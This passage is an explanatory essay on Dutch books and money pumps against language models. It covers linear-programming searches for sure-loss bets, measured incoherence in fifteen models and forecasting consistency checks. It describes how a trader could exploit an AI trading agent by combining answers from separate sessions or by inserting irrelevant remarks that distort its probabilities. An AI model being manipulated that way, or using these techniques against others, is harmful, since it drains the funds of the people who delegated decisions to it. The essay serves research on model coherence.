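| Indifferent at step 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a gap from step 3 to step 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

None of these curves falls, so all three models score perfectly on consistency, but only the first behaves as if it had complete preferences. The second prefers step 5 to step 3 when it compares them directly, yet it can't rank either against the alternative. To test whether current models have preferential gaps, researchers could look for runs of even splits like the second model's, then check whether the model ranks those steps when it compares them directly.

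## Can current AI systems be exploited through their inconsistencies?

Exploiting a language model's inconsistent answers requires turning them into trades. Researchers have made the most progress with probabilities, because they can treat a stated probability as the price of a bet and use a computer to search for the most profitable set of bets against the model.

### Finding the largest Dutch book

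Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. If a trader sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60, and another that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50, the trader collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps $0.10 whether or not it rains.

With two events he can spot this at a glance. With fourteen, the best Dutch book may combine many bets, and Andrews proposes finding it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints when everything is proportional to the amounts chosen. It works like this:

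1. List the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Choose a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy the ticket from the model and negative to sell it. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, the trader's profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events.
3. Find the stakes that make the lowest of these profits as high as possible, while keeping the total stake, Σ|bᵢ|, at or below 1.

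Without the limit on the total stake, the profit would have no maximum, because doubling every bet doubles it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the probabilities of language-model agents. It sets no limit on the stake, so it records only whether a Dutch book exists.

In the rain example, the trader's profit is 0.4b₁ − 0.5b₂ if it rains and −0.6b₁ + 0.5b₂ if it doesn't. His best choice is to sell half a ticket of each kind, which earns him $0.05 either way. The earlier Dutch book sold two whole tickets for a profit of $0.10 on a total stake of 2, so this is the same bet at half the size.

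The guaranteed profit per unit staked also measures how far the model is from coherence. Changing each of its probabilities by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, would make them add up to 1, and any other correction would change at least one of them by more. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked always equals the smallest adjustment that makes all the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the biggest change to any one probability.

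A model could therefore protect itself by keeping a margin. If it paid 5 cents less than its probability implied when buying and charged 5 cents more when selling, the trader would get $0.55 and $0.45 for his two tickets and make no profit.

### What fifteen models would have lost

Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to be in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges (a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise), which can be combined into 14 events. Each model answered each question in a separate session and couldn't see its other answers, much as if 14 different users had asked.

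They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, the guaranteed profit averaged about $2.10 per $1,000 staked. In one unusually bad case, the model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. A trader could buy the two separate tickets for 78 cents, sell the combined one for 82 cents, and keep the difference.

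GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, and betting against it made an average profit of 0.199, or $199 on $1,000. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, fell in between. Being newer and stronger in other ways evidently doesn't make a model harder to bet against. But the researchers used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some of the differences may come from how much the models reasoned before they answered.

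The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model was asked each question five times and gave the same answer every time for 95% of them. Averaging its answers only modestly reduced the profit a trader could make from them. A trader who found a mispricing could therefore expect it to still be there when he came back to exploit it.

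When the researchers put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the profit from exploiting its inconsistencies fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what was left. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped. The model can apparently make its forecasts consistent when it sees related questions together, but doesn't do so when it sees only one.

The researchers also added a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent. One of the most damaging was an admission of ignorance followed by a guess that the probability was "around 70%". Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

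Anyone who plans to let a model trade should worry that a trader who can talk to it may be able to create an inconsistency instead of having to find one. If a remark pulls the model's probability towards 70% both for an event and for its opposite, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1.

### Arbitrage between related forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for similar gaps in forecasts about politics, business and other news. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the model each question separately.

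Their trader deals with an automated market maker, which changes its price as he buys or sells, so each trade makes the next one less profitable. With a market maker's subsidy of $1, which sets the scale of the bets, he earns only about $0.01 from the prices 0.6 and 0.5. By this measure, an error is also more serious when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite miss a total of 1 by the same 0.1, but he earns about $0.057 from them.

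They counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the profit was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, often failed:

| What coherence requires | Failures on prediction-market questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
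| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

These figures are nearly two years old and may not describe the best current models. They do show that reasoning before each answer was not enough to make the tested models' separate answers consistent.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more consistent. For each question, their program asked a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, for forecasts on related questions, then replaced the original answer with the one a trader would have bet on. This improved consistency on the kinds of relation the program used, but did not reliably improve consistency on other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Inconsistencies can remain even on the kinds of relation the program uses. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Averaging each answer with the next gives 0.55 and 0.65 for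 the first two, which still differ by 0.1.

Training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts works better, though unevenly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for the accuracy of its forecasts. They did not reward consistency, but arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests still fell by 15% overall. Violations of the rules for "A and B" fell by 75%, but the average violation for an event and its opposite rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063.

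This is a small, direct test of the idea that pressure for good results removes incoherence as a by-product. The pressure reduced incoherence on average, but it made the simplest Dutch book more profitable. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes making the absence of Dutch books a training objective, as Andrews does, which would at least target incoherence directly.

### From prices to trades

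According to Andrews, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, 2025) shows that incoherent probabilities expose language models to Dutch books and that intransitive preferences expose them to money pumps. The paper also proposes correcting a model's answers after it gives them. If this kind of correction works, a developer can sell a system that resists these schemes even though the model inside it does not.

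A money pump built from a model's stated preferences shows that the model is exploitable in principle. To profit in practice, a trader also needs those preferences to stay the same while he makes his offers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the inconsistencies in models' choices, and rejects that explanation for every combination of model and data set examined. This gives some reason to think the inconsistencies could be stable enough to exploit.

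The test is stricter than a check for cycles, though. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it passes only if it chooses A over C at least 70% of the time. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would fail, but it would still usually prefer A to C, so there would be no cycle for the usual money pump to exploit.

Traders can also exploit expected changes in a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 today, but expects to give it 0.6 on average after reading tomorrow's weather report. It will sell tickets that pay out if it rains for less today than it expects to pay for them tomorrow, and a trader can turn the difference into a certain profit with suitable side bets on the report. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest sure loss when the model can't lose more than it has. The loss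 is D/(1+D) of the model's starting wealth, where D is the distance between its present probabilities and the expected later ones. In this example D is 0.1, so the model can lose about 9%.

### What the models stood to lose

The losses in both sets of forecasting experiments are hypothetical. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade against the forecasts they studied, and that the "profits" they report only measure incoherence. Their models gave probabilities but were never offered bets, so they had no chance to refuse any. In the main experiment, the models also weren't shown the other bets that would make up the book. Paleka and colleagues likewise used their market maker to score forecasts, and their models answered each question without being shown the related ones.

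Combining answers from separate sessions gives the trader an unfair advantage by the standards of the philosophical argument. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. A trader who has collected 14 answers from 14 sessions knows all of them, but in each session the model has access to only one. His profit therefore doesn't show that the model would knowingly accept a sure loss, and the result with all 14 questions together suggests that GPT-OSS-120B mostly would not. But a real trader has no reason to play fair, and he can use this advantage if a company lets customers open as many sessions as they like.

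A model also might not bet at the odds it gives. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully explain the models' choices. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 might refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, or it might pay 70. Testing for Dutch books using stated probabilities would then miss some real weaknesses and find others that don't exist.

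When a model trades, it usually does so with someone else's money. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a model's circular choices to drain the wealth of the person who delegated decisions to it. The loss gives that person a reason to change or replace the model, but the model may not detect the problem. The incentive to make it coherent therefore depends on whether the owner notices the loss.

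### Are next-word predictors bound to be exploitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for the much stronger conclusion that language models are bound to be incoherent because they are next-word predictors. Given some text, they calculate how likely each word is to come next, and their output reflects those probabilities. Goldstein claims that if people ask such a system for probabilities, its answers will be open to a Dutch book, and if they ask it to choose between actions, its preferences will be intransitive and open to a money pump. In his view, this happens because picking the most valuable action is a different kind of task from picking the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt. He also suggests that people might use this weakness to keep such systems under control.

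The company board with circular majorities shows how prediction could produce a money pump. Suppose a third of the people who write about dividends, factories and shops rank them as Alice does, a third as Bob does and a third as Carol does. A model that correctly predicts the most common answer to each pairwise comparison will give circular answers, as the board does, even though every writer is consistent.

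But this happens because of the particular mix of writers. If everyone ranked the three plans as Alice does, the same model would have transitive preferences. A network that produces one word at a time can still give coherent probabilities, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. The argument gives a good reason to expect incoherence from a system that imitates a varied population, but a much weaker reason to expect it from every system built from a next-word predictor.

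*Reinforcement learning* weakens it further. A model trained this way still calculates a probability for each possible next word, but training has raised the probability of words that earned reward, whether or not people often write them. The most likely answer can then be the most valuable one. Chandak and colleagues' results only partly fit this picture, because the reward made most kinds of forecast more consistent but one kind less so. Reinforcement learning removes Goldstein's reason for thinking coherence is impossible, but it doesn't guarantee coherence.

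*Reasoning first* lets a model work out related answers before it replies. Asked for the chance of a small rise, it could estimate the probabilities of all four ranges and check that they add up to 1 before answering. Tests of preferences have mostly found that reasoning improves consistency, but models seem to become able to give coherent answers before they do so routinely. o1-mini reasoned and still contradicted itself on more than half of the negation questions. GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons, was coherent across its 14 forecasts only when someone else laid them out together.

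*A record of past trades* could do more than either. An agent with a ledger can look up the price it gave for a bet on rain before it prices a bet on no rain, and it can refuse a swap that would return it to an earlier position with less money. These checks are simple enough for an ordinary program to run, regardless of the language model's output. But the ledger would add to the model's input, and Andrews and Sarkar's remarks about coffee and phone batteries show that extra text can do harm. A trader could also exploit inconsistencies between copies of the agent that don't share a ledger.

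Even if all three methods worked, Goldstein's title would still be true in one sense, because no system with limited computing power is ideally rational. But the same is true of people, companies and all other programs, so it doesn't show that language models are especially easy to exploit.

### A trial with real money

Someone who can question a current model in separate sessions can often find inconsistent prices, and for some models the gaps are large. This easily meets one of Bales's conditions for real exploitation, which is knowing the agent's weaknesses. However, no result described here shows a deployed system losing money through a Dutch book or a money pump. For the most coherent model, a margin of a fifth of a cent on each $1 ticket would wipe out an exploiter's average profit, and ordinary trading fees could do the same.

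An experiment could settle much of the rest by giving an agent an account with real money in it, letting it set its own margins, and allowing it to refuse any offer. The researchers would vary two things, whether the agent sees the whole list of offers in advance and whether it keeps a record of its trades:

| | No record of past trades | Keeps a record |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one offer at a time | Closest to the forecasting experiments so far | Tests whether memory is enough protection |
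| Sees every offer in advance | Tests whether foresight is enough protection | Closest to the standard in Gustafsson's arguments |

If the agent lost money only when it had neither foresight nor a record, its inconsistency would be easy to fix with engineering. Sure losses when it had both would be far more serious, because the agent would be paying for something it knew it could keep for free. Repeating the offers would show whether it learns to stop paying.

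The trader should be able to talk to the agent, since irrelevant remarks may be his best tool, and the experimenters should subtract the cost of his search from his winnings. They would also need to test beliefs and choices together. In a test Andrews describes, a model repeatedly divides a budget among tickets that each pay out in a different state of the world, at prices that change each round. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) gives the exact condition under which all the model's purchases fit one set of probabilities and one utility function that values each extra dollar no more than the last. When Andrews wrote in August 2026, nobody appeared to have tried this test on a language model.
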